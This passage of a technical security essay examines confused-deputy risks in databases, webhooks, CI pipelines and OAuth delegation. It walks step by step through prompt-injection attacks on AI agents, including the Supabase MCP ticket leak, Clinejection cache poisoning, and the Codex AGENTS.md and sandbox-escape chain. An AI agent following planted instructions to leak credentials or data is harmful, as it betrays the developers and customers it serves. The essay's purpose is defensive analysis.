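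In second-order injection, an attacker's text is stored in a database and later runs as part of a program's command. Chris Anley described it in a 2002 paper on Microsoft's SQL Server. In his example, an attacker registers under a name that later causes a password-change page to reset the administrator's password. A filter on the registration form is a poor defence, because developers would have to anticipate how every later program will use the name. Each program has to keep stored text separate from its commands, even when the text comes from the company's own database.

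AI agents also read stored text later, and nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data for language models. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an attack that combines SQL injection with prompt injection. Anthropic had published a small demonstration program that connects agents to a database, and the program pasted user text into its SQL commands. An attacker could use SQL injection to create a support ticket containing a planted instruction and mark it "open", which skipped a check meant to hold back suspicious tickets. An agent sorting the open tickets would then read the instruction and could email a customer list to the attacker.

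Trend Micro reported the flaw in June 2025. Anthropic replied that the program was an archived demonstration and outside the scope of its reporting scheme. That position is reasonable for the original program, but Trend Micro warns that thousands of copies could still contain the same line of code.

### Whose rights a trigger uses

A database trigger can run an action as soon as a row is stored. The shop's payout trigger uses SECURITY DEFINER, so it runs with its owner's rights. PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* lists SECURITY INVOKER as the default, which uses the rights of whoever changed the table.

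Both settings can produce a confused deputy. SECURITY INVOKER puts whoever changes the table at risk. An engineer could attach a trigger to a table they own, and when an administrator added a row, the engineer's code would run with the administrator's rights. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* warns that triggers let users "Trojan horse" others with relative ease, and recommends tight control over who can create them.

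With SECURITY DEFINER, the owner is at risk. In the shop, any program that can add a refund row can cause a payout.

The setting also needs careful programming. When code mentions a table or function by name, PostgreSQL looks for it in a list of schemas (named groups of database objects) called the search path. An attacker who can create objects in one of those schemas may be able to plant a function with the name the trigger expects, and the trigger will run it with the owner's rights. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* advises engineers to set the search path in the code's definition, stop untrusted users from creating objects, and restrict who may execute the code. The last restriction matters even for a trigger, because without it a user could attach the shop's payout code to a suitable table of their own and cause payouts by adding rows.

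These precautions keep an attacker from replacing the payout code. They do not prevent the southern refund, because in that case the correct code runs with the rights the engineers gave it.

### Rules for individual rows

Ordinary database permissions cover a whole table, so a role that may add refund rows may add them for any order. Row-level security adds rules, called policies, that restrict which rows each user can read or change. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* notes that tables have no policies by default. The shop could write this one for support workers in the northern region:

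```sql
ALTER TABLE refunds ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY northern_refunds ON refunds
  FOR INSERT TO support_north
  WITH CHECK (EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM orders
    WHERE orders.id = refunds.order_id
      AND orders.region = 'north'));
```

Before the database accepts a new row, it looks up the order and confirms that the region is northern. The lookup uses the rights of whoever is adding the row, so northern support workers must also have permission to read the orders table.

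If Ben connected to the database himself, this policy would stop his refund on order 7731. In the chain, however, other roles do the work:

| Role | Where the shop uses it | Effect of row-level policies |
|---|---|---|
| support_north | Nowhere in the refund chain | Limits Ben to northern orders |
| The function's role | Adding the refund row | Policies apply, but must allow both regions because the function also serves Mara |
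| The table owner | Running the payout trigger | Exempt, unless the owner turns on FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY |
| Superusers and roles marked BYPASSRLS | Administration | Always exempt |

The exemptions come from PostgreSQL's own rules. Turning on the FORCE option for the payout table would subject the trigger to that table's policies, but the database would still identify the trigger as the table owner and have no record of Ben.

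Row-level security matters most where users can query a database directly. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers, gives each app a public key for direct queries and relies on row-level policies to stop users from accessing each other's rows. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that AI agents now create about 60% of the databases on Supabase's platform.

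Developers often leave database tables open to the public. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* cites a September 2026 study by UpGuard Research of about 300,000 websites that use Supabase. The study found 16,326 databases, or roughly 5% of the number of sites, with tables that anyone could read, and 9,104 of them held personal data. Since 30 October, Supabase has not exposed new tables by default, but existing tables keep their old settings. Row-level policies also don't hide columns. Abbi Labs' *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?* (2026) explains that a policy that lets visitors see a profile's username also lets them request the email address in the same row.

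### The ticket that read a private table

Even correct row-level policies don't help if an agent connects through a role that is exempt from them. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison describes a demonstration of this by the AI security company General Analysis in July 2025. It used Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, and Supabase's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which lets an agent run database queries.

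1. The attacker writes to an app's support desk through a public form. The form's database role, anon, can only create that customer's own tickets and messages. One message contains instructions addressed to the coding agent.
2. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent connects with a key for service_role, a role that row-level policies don't restrict.
3. The agent reads the message and treats it as part of its task. It queries a private table, integration_tokens, and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message.
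4. The attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the app's support workers had a third role, which let them read and answer tickets but not access sensitive tables. An agent connected through that role could have read the planted message, but its query on the private table would have failed. With service_role, the database allowed all the agent's queries, much as ServiceNow's access rules allowed everything the administrator's agents did.

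Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It said that row-level security remained fully enforced, because the connection in the demonstration had higher privileges. It also said that any language model with tools and private data has the same weakness.

The last point is right, as the ServiceNow case shows. The point about row-level security is also accurate, but it is little help to a developer whose agent uses an exempt role. The absence of reported leaks is weak evidence that none occurred, because in the database logs such a leak could look like an ordinary query from the developer's own tool.

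Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, and had tried using other models to detect dangerous text. It acknowledged that these measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live data of real customers, though it noted that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database. This advice doesn't work for a support agent like Ben's, which needs real tickets.

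Supabase has since changed how agents connect:

| Date | Change | Effect on an attack like the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A hosted server, with a choice of which groups of tools the agent gets | An agent without the database tools can't run the query, but can't list tickets either |
| August 2026 | Company-managed login for Claude, under which queries run with each employee's existing role | Blocks the private read only if the employee lacks that access |
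| October 2026 | Software for adding an agent server to a customer's own app, where each call runs as the signed-in user | Policies block the read unless the user may see the private table |

When Supabase launched its hosted server, it acknowledged that the server offered agents either all permissions or none. Developers who set up the login application by hand must still grant write access to every category of permission, according to Supabase's current documentation. Supabase recommends read-only mode but says the connection can write unless the developer includes that setting in the server's address.

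### A link that ran a query

In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a different way to reach a privileged Supabase connection. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P* describes the flaw, which was in Supabase Studio, the web dashboard where developers view and edit their tables. A link to Studio can include a filter, such as one that shows only recent orders. Studio copied one kind of filter value straight into a database command, so an attacker could put their own command in a link. If a logged-in developer opened the link, the page would run the command as it loaded, over the dashboard's privileged connection. The attacker needed to know the project's identifier and a table number that was fairly easy to guess.

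Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MEXHXGNE* describes a similar flaw on another Studio page. That page saved the attacker's text in the developer's browser and ran it again on later visits, so the flaw was also a second-order injection.

Supabase has fixed both flaws. It released the patches on 15 April and 3 May, before the reports reached it on 4 May, the date given in Anthropic's timeline. Anthropic published the details on 17 August. The model found the flaws by reading the code, and Anthropic had not reproduced either attack on a running system, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than a working demonstration.

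The flaws also show that Studio verifies the developer's login but not who wrote the query, which can come from a stranger's link. In 2024, somebody reported that Studio's query address accepted arbitrary commands. Tenable's *CVE-2024-24213* records Supabase's answer that an authorised user was meant to enter commands there and that "nothing is injected." That answer assumed that the user writes the command. Supabase's guidelines for Studio, copied on SkillsMP, now require "proven authorship", meaning that users may run any command they wrote themselves but none that an outsider could influence. The patches mark approved pieces of SQL with a special data type, so that automatic checks can flag ordinary text used in their place.

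In both the ticket demonstration and the Studio flaws, an outsider's text reached a developer's privileged connection, and the database accepted the resulting command because the developer had the necessary rights. Supabase could close the Studio flaws by correcting code, because a database interprets the same command the same way every time. The ticket attack depends on how a model responds to a message, so there is no equivalent line of code to correct, and warnings only change the odds that the attack succeeds. The authorship rule is also hard to apply to an agent, which composes its queries after reading text from strangers.

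### What the remedies cost

A read-only connection would have stopped the last part of the ticket attack, because the agent could not have written the stolen data into the ticket. Supabase's version runs queries as a read-only database user and turns off tools that make changes, so the agent can no longer answer tickets or record refunds through that connection. The remaining risk, which Willison considers enormous, is that the agent can still read everything the role permits, and if it has another tool that sends email or opens web pages, an attacker can try to get the data out that way.

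Withholding write permissions from a database role may not make it read-only, because the role may still be able to call a SECURITY DEFINER function that writes with the function owner's rights. Engineers also have to restrict access to those functions or make the whole transaction read-only.

Running each query under the requester's identity limits reads as well as writes. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) describes how this works in Supabase's October release. The user signs in and approves the agent, the agent's later calls carry the user's token, and the server verifies the token before it queries the database. The tools don't need the service_role key, so row-level policies apply to every query.

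This requires correct policies on every table, and it protects less when the user has wide access. In the demonstration, an agent working for the developer could still copy the private table if the developer's own permissions allowed it. In Ben's chain, the token does not get past the queue. The function could switch to Ben's database role before adding the row, but it would need permission to switch to every worker's role, including Mara's. Anyone who took control of the function, or forged the name in a queue message, could then make it use Mara's role.

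The shop could also put the regional check in the payout trigger, if the function recorded the requester in each refund row:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION pay_refund() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = shop, pg_temp
AS $$
BEGIN
  IF NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM orders o
    JOIN refund_rights r ON r.region = o.region
    WHERE o.id = NEW.order_id
      AND r.worker = NEW.requester
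      AND NEW.amount <= r.max_amount
  ) THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Requester may not refund this order';
  END IF;
  INSERT INTO payouts (order_id, amount)
  VALUES (NEW.order_id, NEW.amount);
  RETURN NEW;
END;
$$;
```

For order 7731, the trigger finds no row that gives Ben rights in the southern region, so it raises an error. The trigger runs in the same transaction as the insertion, so the database rolls back the refund row. The trigger also checks rows added in other ways, such as by an engineer by hand, and enforces the $100 limit that only the gateway enforced before. A table owner or superuser could still disable the trigger.

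The shop has to keep its orders and refund rights where the trigger can read them, and update the trigger whenever the refund rules change. The trigger also refuses the refund after the agent has told Ben that the shop accepted it, so someone has to correct this with him. And the trigger treats the name in the row as correct, so the returns desk's faulty program could still get the southern refund paid by entering Mara's name, unless an earlier step verifies a signed record of the requester.

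## Webhooks, scheduled jobs and build pipelines

Once the trigger has added a payout row, the webhook sender finds the row and reports it to the payment provider without a further request. Other automated work starts at a set time, such as two in the morning, or when a stranger files a bug report. The component that acts can often verify what started it, but that rarely establishes whether anyone was authorised to cause the result.

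### What a signed webhook proves

The shop and the payment provider share a secret key, k. To send a webhook with body b at time t, the shop computes a signature

s = HMAC(k, t ‖ "." ‖ b),

where ‖ joins pieces of text end to end. HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. It applies H twice:

HMAC(k, m) = H(k₁ ‖ H(k₂ ‖ m)),

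where k₁ and k₂ are two fixed variations of k. One pass would be risky, because with many common hash functions, someone who knows H(k ‖ m) but not k can add text to the end of m and compute the right value for the longer message.

The shop puts t and s in the headers. The provider repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key, using the exact bytes that arrived, and rejects the request if the results differ.

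A match therefore proves that a holder of the key produced this body and this timestamp. In the southern refund, the provider receives an instruction to pay $95 on order 7731 with a valid signature. The webhook sender signs whatever payout rows it finds, so the signature is equally valid whether Ben, Mara or the returns desk's faulty program caused the row. Adding Ben's name to the body would only prove that the shop had written his name there. The provider can use its own records to check, for example, whether the customer paid for the order and whether the refund exceeds the payment. It has no record of the shop's regions, so the shop has to check Ben's rights before it signs.

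A signature also stays valid when copied, so an attacker who finds a signed request in a log file can send it again, which is called a replay. The signed text includes the timestamp so that the receiver can reject old requests. Stripe's software, for instance, rejects webhooks more than five minutes old by default. To block a replay within those five minutes, the receiver also needs an identifier for each event in the signed text and a list of the identifiers it has already handled. It should keep that list for much longer than five minutes, because a sender may retry a failed webhook for days, each time with a fresh timestamp and signature.

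The timestamp records when the shop sent the webhook, which may be long after anyone decided to make the refund. If a nightly job resends failed payouts, a week-old payout gets a new timestamp and passes the five-minute test.

### Callback addresses

Many APIs let the caller choose where a webhook sends its data. If Ben's agent is allowed to register callback addresses, an attacker could plant text in a ticket that leads it to register the attacker's address. The shop would then send the attacker a correctly signed report of every new order. The reports would continue after the agent had finished its task and Ben's token had expired, because the registration is a standing instruction. Permission to register a webhook should therefore be separate from permission to read an order, even though both appear to concern the same data.

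An attacker can also choose a webhook address inside the sender's own network. Some internal services answer any request from a neighbouring machine, and cloud servers often have a local address that provides temporary credentials. The attacker can't reach these from outside, but the webhook sender can. This attack, called server-side request forgery, makes the sender a confused deputy whose extra authority comes from its place in the network.

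The usual defence is a list of approved destinations. A service that must accept customers' own addresses can refuse those that lead to internal machines, but it has to check each address both at registration and when it sends, because the owner of a domain name can later point it somewhere else. It also has to refuse redirects or check each new destination the same way.

### Stored connections

Workflow-automation platforms let people build chains like the shop's without writing much code. Mara might build one that issues a refund whenever the returns desk submits a form. She logs in to the refund system once, and the platform stores the token as a connection. Every later run uses that connection, so anyone who can submit the form can trigger refunds, including southern ones, with Mara's rights.

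If the automation runs with the rights of whoever uses it, the risk falls on the user instead. Push Security's *Automation workflow sharing* describes how an attacker can share an automation that looks safe but acts maliciously on behalf of the person who runs it. A long series of steps can hide the harmful one from a quick inspection. PostgreSQL's two trigger settings create the same two risks.

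A vulnerability from January 2026 shows how an outsider can reach a stored connection. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) describes finding it in Anthropic's software for running Claude Code on GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub. An administrator installs Anthropic's GitHub app on a project once. By default, the agent can then use the app's permission to change the project's code, automation files and issues (public bug reports and requests).

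Anthropic's software was meant to start the agent only for people with write access to the project. It made an exception for GitHub apps, since an administrator normally installs those. But an app can open an issue on any public project, even one where it isn't installed. An attacker could therefore create an app and use it to open an issue, which would start the agent on text the attacker had written. RyotaK showed that such text could lead the agent to copy its job's credentials into the issue. The attacker could exchange these for a token with write access to the whole project. Anthropic's repository for the software used a similar automation, so an attacker could have altered code that many other projects run.

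Anthropic fixed the flaw on 16 January, four days after the report. The faulty check identified the type of account that started the job but didn't look up that account's rights in the project.

### The Cline release

A month later, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. Cline had a build pipeline, a series of automated jobs that test, package and publish software. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a job in which Claude Code read and responded to each new GitHub issue. Any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue. The job copied the issue's title into the prompt for Claude Code, which could run shell commands.

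The maintainers had restricted the job in other ways. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), it could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code and had no publishing tokens. Other jobs had those tokens, including one that published a test version of Cline every night at about 2 a.m. UTC.

The two jobs shared a cache, where GitHub keeps files between runs so that jobs don't have to download them again. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains that any job on a project's main branch can read and write this cache, even if its configuration never mentions caching. Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker could get from an issue to the publishing tokens as follows:

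1. The attacker opens an issue whose title leads the agent to install a software package. The package runs the attacker's code during installation, before the model can inspect it.
2. The code can't overwrite existing cache entries, so it fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the old entries to make room.
3. The code saves infected files under the names that the nightly job looks for.
4. The nightly job loads those files, and the attacker's code runs inside it, with access to the publishing tokens.

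GitHub had made the second step much easier on 20 November 2025, when it began deleting entries as soon as a project's cache exceeded 10 GB, instead of once a day.

The tokens for nightly releases also worked for production releases. Two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline tie a token to the publisher, so one token covers all the publisher's products. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, tokens can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases.

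Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no substantive reply to several further messages, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But it deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it used to confirm the change did not show the one still active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

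The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). The release still stayed available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts each download as a separate developer's machine. Downloads can include repeat installations and automated build servers, so the number of developers affected was probably smaller.

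The release differed from the previous one in its version number and one added instruction, which installed the AI agent program OpenClaw. Cline compared the files and found the main program identical byte for byte, and it calls the addition benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent, since it has broad access to the computer and can keep running in the background after the user removes Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that the official advisory rates the incident low severity. That rating fits what the release did, but someone with the same token could have published almost anything.

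Khan's research and the real attack are easy to run together, and the evidence for each step differs:

| Step | What Khan did | Evidence about the real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title makes the agent run code | Reproduced it in a copy of Cline's repository, where every attempt worked | grith identifies issue 8904, opened on 28 January; Khan calls this route the most obvious but does not confirm it |
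| Infected files enter the cache | Did not test it on Cline, but had used the technique elsewhere | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Khan's own public tool |
| Attacker obtains publishing tokens | Did not attempt it | An anonymous emailer claimed on 10 February to have working tokens |
| Unauthorised release | Did not attempt it | Cline confirms that someone used the npm token it had failed to revoke |

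Nobody has publicly established that one person carried out all four steps. mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a record of an AI-run forensic investigation, leaves open whether whoever opened the issue also published the release, or someone else obtained the tokens. Snyk writes that the attacker exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, but Cline had removed the vulnerable job by then. If the token came from the nightly job, the theft probably happened before 9 February. The suspicious failures came before Khan's article, so the article did not cause them.

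### Why restricting the first job did not help

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Clinejection*, observes that the issue job's lack of publishing secrets limited what a prompt injection could do directly. It did little to limit the indirect damage. Write A(j) for the actions that job j may take, W(j) for the places it can write, and R(k) for the places from which another job k takes its input. If

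W(j) ∩ R(k) ≠ ∅

and job k runs what it finds there without checking it, an attacker who controls j can also use A(k). At Cline, A(issue job) contained no right to publish, but the cache belonged to both W(issue job) and R(nightly job). The maintainers had cut down the first job's permissions and left its shared storage alone. A reviewer would have had to list the places where it could write, find every job that read them, and repeat the exercise for those jobs.

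In the permission chains that Liu and colleagues found between serverless functions, an attacker needed some right to start, change or supply code to another function. At Cline, the issue job needed no rights over the nightly job, because the nightly job ran on a schedule and fetched the infected files itself.

Attackers can exploit a shared cache without an AI agent. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers combined a poisoned cache with an unsafe job that handled outsiders' code contributions, and published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's packages in six minutes. An agent makes such attacks easier to start, because any job that lets it read public issues and run commands may give strangers a way in.

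OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex, its coding agent. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, started from a job that used Codex to suggest labels for new issues. They got their own code to run, escaped the sandbox, and used cache poisoning to gain control over what OpenAI could publish as its official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. The sandbox, which Cline's job did not have, added a step to the attack but did not stop it.

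### The vendors' own pipelines

Other researchers found that the companies behind the main coding agents had set up their own pipelines unsafely. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's GitHub software could expose a pipeline's secrets when the agent read untrusted content. The broadest findings came from Elad Meged of the security company Novee, who presented *Trusted Enough to Run* at the Black Hat conference in August. *Black Hat USA 2026* (Arent, 2026) lists the talk and says that Meged broke the official pipeline agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he tested each agent on its maker's own repository with default settings, so the companies could not blame a customer's configuration.

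The Codex flaw works much like Cline's. OpenAI's job ran the agent twice in the same folder, with more privileges the second time. During the first run, an attacker could get instructions written into AGENTS.md, a file Codex reads for project guidance. The second run then followed them as trusted instructions.

Google's Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but a command could still read them from its parent process. Google gave this flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust.

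Anthropic's case took three rounds. Claude Code ran 23 security checks on each command, but the checks treated one option as harmless text, and another program later used that text as the location of a program to run. Anthropic patched this and later removed the agent's shell access. Meged then got secrets out through commands that read data and needed no approval, and eventually through public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Removing the shell made the attack harder, but the agent could still reach secrets and affect something outsiders could see.

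Anthropic's published example for sorting issues had a different weakness, which RyotaK reported in January. It let anyone start the agent and gave the job permission to edit issues. Anthropic's documentation called outside access risky but accepted it for jobs with such limited permissions. RyotaK showed how an attacker could steal that job's token and wait for a trusted developer to open an issue addressed to a second, more powerful agent. The attacker could then edit the issue before the second agent read it, and that job's check would still pass because it looked at who had opened the issue. Many projects had the same problem because they had copied the example. Anthropic's software now ignores issues and comments edited after the job starts.

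### How well the fixes work

Cline no longer uses caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. This closes the route through the cache and loses only the few minutes per build that Khan estimates caching saves. According to Willison's summary, the two jobs used the same cache key. Giving them different keys would not have been enough, because a job can write entries under any key. Either the platform has to keep the caches separate or the release job has to ignore them. Neither measure would have stopped the attacks through AGENTS.md or an edited issue, which used other shared storage.

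Separate credentials limit the damage an attacker can do only if they grant different powers. Cline's nightly and production tokens were separate but had the same powers in practice. Khan recommends a separate package and publishing account for nightly releases, so that someone who stole the nightly credentials could infect only the people who install test versions.

Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Its release job now gets a short-lived statement of identity from GitHub, which npm accepts as authorisation to publish. Such a credential, if stolen in early February, would have expired before the 17th. Likhith says that Cline's earlier releases already used this method, and the absence of such a statement helped StepSecurity spot the false release. But the old token still worked, so the attacker could publish without the statement. Cline's rule that a maintainer must approve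 production releases had the same gap, because it applied to Cline's own pipeline and the attacker could publish straight to npm.

Short-lived credentials don't help much once hostile code is running inside the release job. The attackers who compromised TanStack extracted a token during the run. Release jobs therefore also need strict limits on what they load.

The most general fix is to treat everything a low-trust job produces as untrusted input. OpenAI split its two Codex runs into isolated jobs, and Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. The researchers warned that other projects with several runs in one workspace may still be vulnerable. Isolation alone does not determine how the second job should use the first one's results.

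An agent that sorts issues can return one word, which ordinary code applies as a label only if it appears on a fixed list. If the job has no other tools, writable storage or secrets, an attacker who completely controls the agent can only cause a wrong label. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, advises against letting outsiders start the agent at all, since even its API key is worth stealing.

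Software files are much harder to check than labels. The suspicious entries in Cline's cache apparently lacked the expected packages and changed a clean-up step in the nightly job, so a scan of only the packages could have missed them. Rebuilding the release from reviewed source code is slower but doesn't require recognising every possible change.

Ben's shop can't rebuild a refund from source code, but its webhook sender is in a similar position to Cline's nightly job. The sender holds a key that an outside company trusts, and it acts on rows that other programs write. It could therefore repeat the payout trigger's check before signing, which would also catch payout rows that someone had added directly without a refund.

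## Passing the requester's authority down the chain

A regional check in the payout trigger or the webhook sender depends on the requester's name being correct, but any program that can write to the refund queue can put any name in a message. The main fix is to send evidence of who asked and what they asked for down the chain, in a form each step can verify for itself. A company can forward the user's own token, exchange it for a new one at each step, or issue a token for a single transaction.

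### Forwarding or exchanging Ben's token

The simplest method is for the refund service to put Ben's token in the queue message. The function can verify the issuer's signature, so the returns desk's faulty program can't claim to act for Mara unless it has her token. The function then looks up Ben's region and refuses order 7731.

But Ben's token shows only that he logged in and what he may generally do. It contains nothing about this refund. Anyone who can read the queue, or a log that an engineer copied the message into, could use the token for other refunds until it expires. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) forbids putting a user's access token inside the tokens it proposes, because a thief could extract the access token and present it to any service that accepts it.

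Exchanging the token reduces this risk. Many web services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth, and its token-exchange extension, RFC 8693, lets a service trade in a token it has received. The refund service would send Ben's token to the company's token server and get back one that works only at the next step. The claims in the new token (the statements it contains) might be:

```json
{
  "aud": "refund-function",
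  "sub": "ben",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-service",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the subject, Ben, whose authority the token represents. The outer `act` claim identifies the service now acting for him, and the inner `act` claim identifies an earlier actor. The function can therefore check both that Ben is allowed this refund and that the refund service is allowed to request it for him. If the server omits `act`, the token identifies only Ben.

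*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) identifies several gaps in this scheme. RFC 8693 defines the `act` claim only for exchanged tokens, so other tokens have no standard place for it. The claim also doesn't show whether the actor is a person, an ordinary service or an AI agent. Many companies infer the actor from the application that obtained the token, although several agents may share one application. McGuinness proposes a common format that also states which authority issued the actor's identifier and, preferably, the type of actor.

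Token exchange also doesn't necessarily tie the token to order 7731. Ordinary OAuth permissions, called scopes, cover a type of action, such as creating refunds, but the function needs to identify the specific refund Ben requested.

### A token for one refund

Transaction tokens contain that detail. The OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been developing them, and version 11 of the draft appeared in July 2026. A transaction token is a short-lived JWT that a single service signs near the start of a request and that later steps receive unchanged. Ben's refund would work like this:

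1. Ben's agent calls the refund API with his ordinary token.
2. The gateway contacts the transaction token service, and each verifies the other's identity. The gateway sends Ben's token, the purpose of the request, and details such as the order and amount.
3. The token service validates Ben's token and checks that the gateway may request this kind of transaction token. It must refuse a purpose wider than Ben's token allows, and must also refuse if it can't determine what Ben's token allows.
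4. The token service adds any facts that later steps will need, such as Ben's region, and signs the result.
5. The gateway sends the new token to the refund service in a header called Txn-Token, and each service passes it on with its own calls.

The draft's example is an order for 100 Microsoft shares, to which the token service adds that the customer is a VIP in the United States. Rewritten for Ben's refund, the claims would be:

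```json
{
  "iat": 1786543200,
  "exp": 1786543560,
  "aud": "shop.example",
  "txn": "97053963-771d-49cc-a4e3-20aad399c312",
  "sub": "ben",
  "req_wl": "gateway.shop.example",
  "scope": "refund.create",
  "tctx": {
    "order": "7731",
    "amount": 95,
    "regions": ["north"]
  }
}
```

The first two values are the times of issue and expiry, and `aud` is the trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules. The `txn` value identifies this transaction, and `req_wl` identifies the component that requested the token. The token service sets `scope` to describe the purpose as narrowly as it can. The `tctx` object holds the details that must stay fixed along the chain, whether they came from the request or from a lookup by the token service.

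Each step must verify the signature, the trust domain and the expiry time. How it then decides whether the claims permit the action is up to the company. The shop's function could do this:

```python
claims = verify(message.token, audience="shop.example")
refund = claims["tctx"]
order = find_order(refund["order"])

if order.region not in refund["regions"]:
    refuse("Requester may not refund this order")

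add_refund(order, refund["amount"], claims["sub"], claims["txn"])
```

Order 7731 is from the southern region and Ben's token lists only the northern region, so the function refuses the refund. Mara's token would list both regions, so her refund would go through. The function now receives different inputs for the two requests, so it can check whether the last action is within the requester's rights, the condition aₙ ∈ A(u) that nothing checked before.

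The code takes the order and the amount from the token and ignores the message body. Otherwise, a program with access to the queue could attach a genuine token for a northern refund to a message about order 7731. The program can't make its own token for Mara, because only the token service has the signing key.

A service that receives a transaction token could copy it and send it again. According to the draft, transaction tokens don't resist such replays. Its suggested defence is for a service to store each `txn` value until the token expires and refuse repeats, which is difficult when several copies of the service don't share a record of those values. The shop's database can also use the `txn` to reject duplicate refund rows, but an agent that repeats a request after a timeout gets a new `txn`, so this check would miss the duplicate.

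The token is valid only inside the shop's trust domain, so the payment provider still receives only the shop's signed webhook. The draft refers to a separate proposal for requests between organisations.

### When the message outlives the token

The sample token in the draft is valid for 360 seconds. If Ben's message waits on the queue for 20 minutes, the function receives a token that expired about 14 minutes earlier and has to reject it.

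The shop can't make its tokens last for days. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require lifetimes of minutes or less because stored tokens are worth stealing. A service may exchange a token for one that expires later only while the original is still valid, and nothing renews a message's token while the message waits in a queue. The draft's section on lifetimes says that batch and offline jobs still get short-lived tokens and refers readers to section 13.1, but in the July version section 13.1 discusses only replays.

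A job can instead start a new transaction. It proves its own identity to the token service and names the subject, either in a JWT it signs or in an unsigned JSON object. In the draft, this option is for scheduled work, and the job may choose the user from whatever information it has.

The refund function could therefore read the name in an old message and request a new token for that person. If the returns desk's program has put Mara's name there, the function requests a token for Mara, the token service signs it, and every later step receives valid evidence that Mara asked for the refund. The token service is now the confused deputy, because it has the authority to vouch for anyone and has used that authority for a program that had false information. The draft requires the token service to check whether a program may obtain the values it requests, but lets each company set the rule. Limiting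 the function to tokens for people who issue refunds would not help, because both Ben and Mara issue them.

The token service needs evidence from the original request that lasts as long as the message. Santos-Grueiro's proposed single-use permit is one candidate. The refund service could obtain a permit for this exact refund while Ben's token is still valid, and the token service could require that permit before issuing a new token in Ben's name. Someone who stole the permit from the queue could trigger only the refund that Ben had already requested.

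### Recording which agent acted

In the token above, `sub` is Ben and `req_wl` is the gateway, so later steps can't distinguish a refund that Ben entered himself from one that his agent requested. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that identifies the agent. The extension copies the `act` claim from the user's access token and adds an `agentic_ctx` claim containing the originating agent, the current agent and the number of hops. When one agent passes work to another, the token service issues a replacement token with an updated `agentic_ctx` but the same `sub` and `act`. With these claims, the shop could let Ben refund $100 by hand but require approval when his agent refunds more than $50.

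When an agent works without a user, the agent itself becomes the subject. The token service should preferably have a registry of agents so that it can recognise them. Raut's draft is an individual proposal, and its May version was due to expire on 23 November 2026. The draft defines a call chain as a sequence of synchronous calls, in which each caller waits for an answer, so it doesn't clearly cover the function after the shop's queue.

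A record of who acted for whom can also be false even if every token is genuine. Chiradeep Chhaya raised this problem on the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. In a token exchange, a service can submit one token for the subject and another for the actor, and RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to check that both come from the same piece of work. A compromised service at the shop could submit Mara's token from one job and the support agent's from another, and get back a properly signed token that falsely records the agent as acting for Mara.

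Chhaya's write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, attributes the weakness to nested `act` claims, which don't protect each step separately. The server's signature covers the whole token but doesn't prove that the earlier delegations took place.

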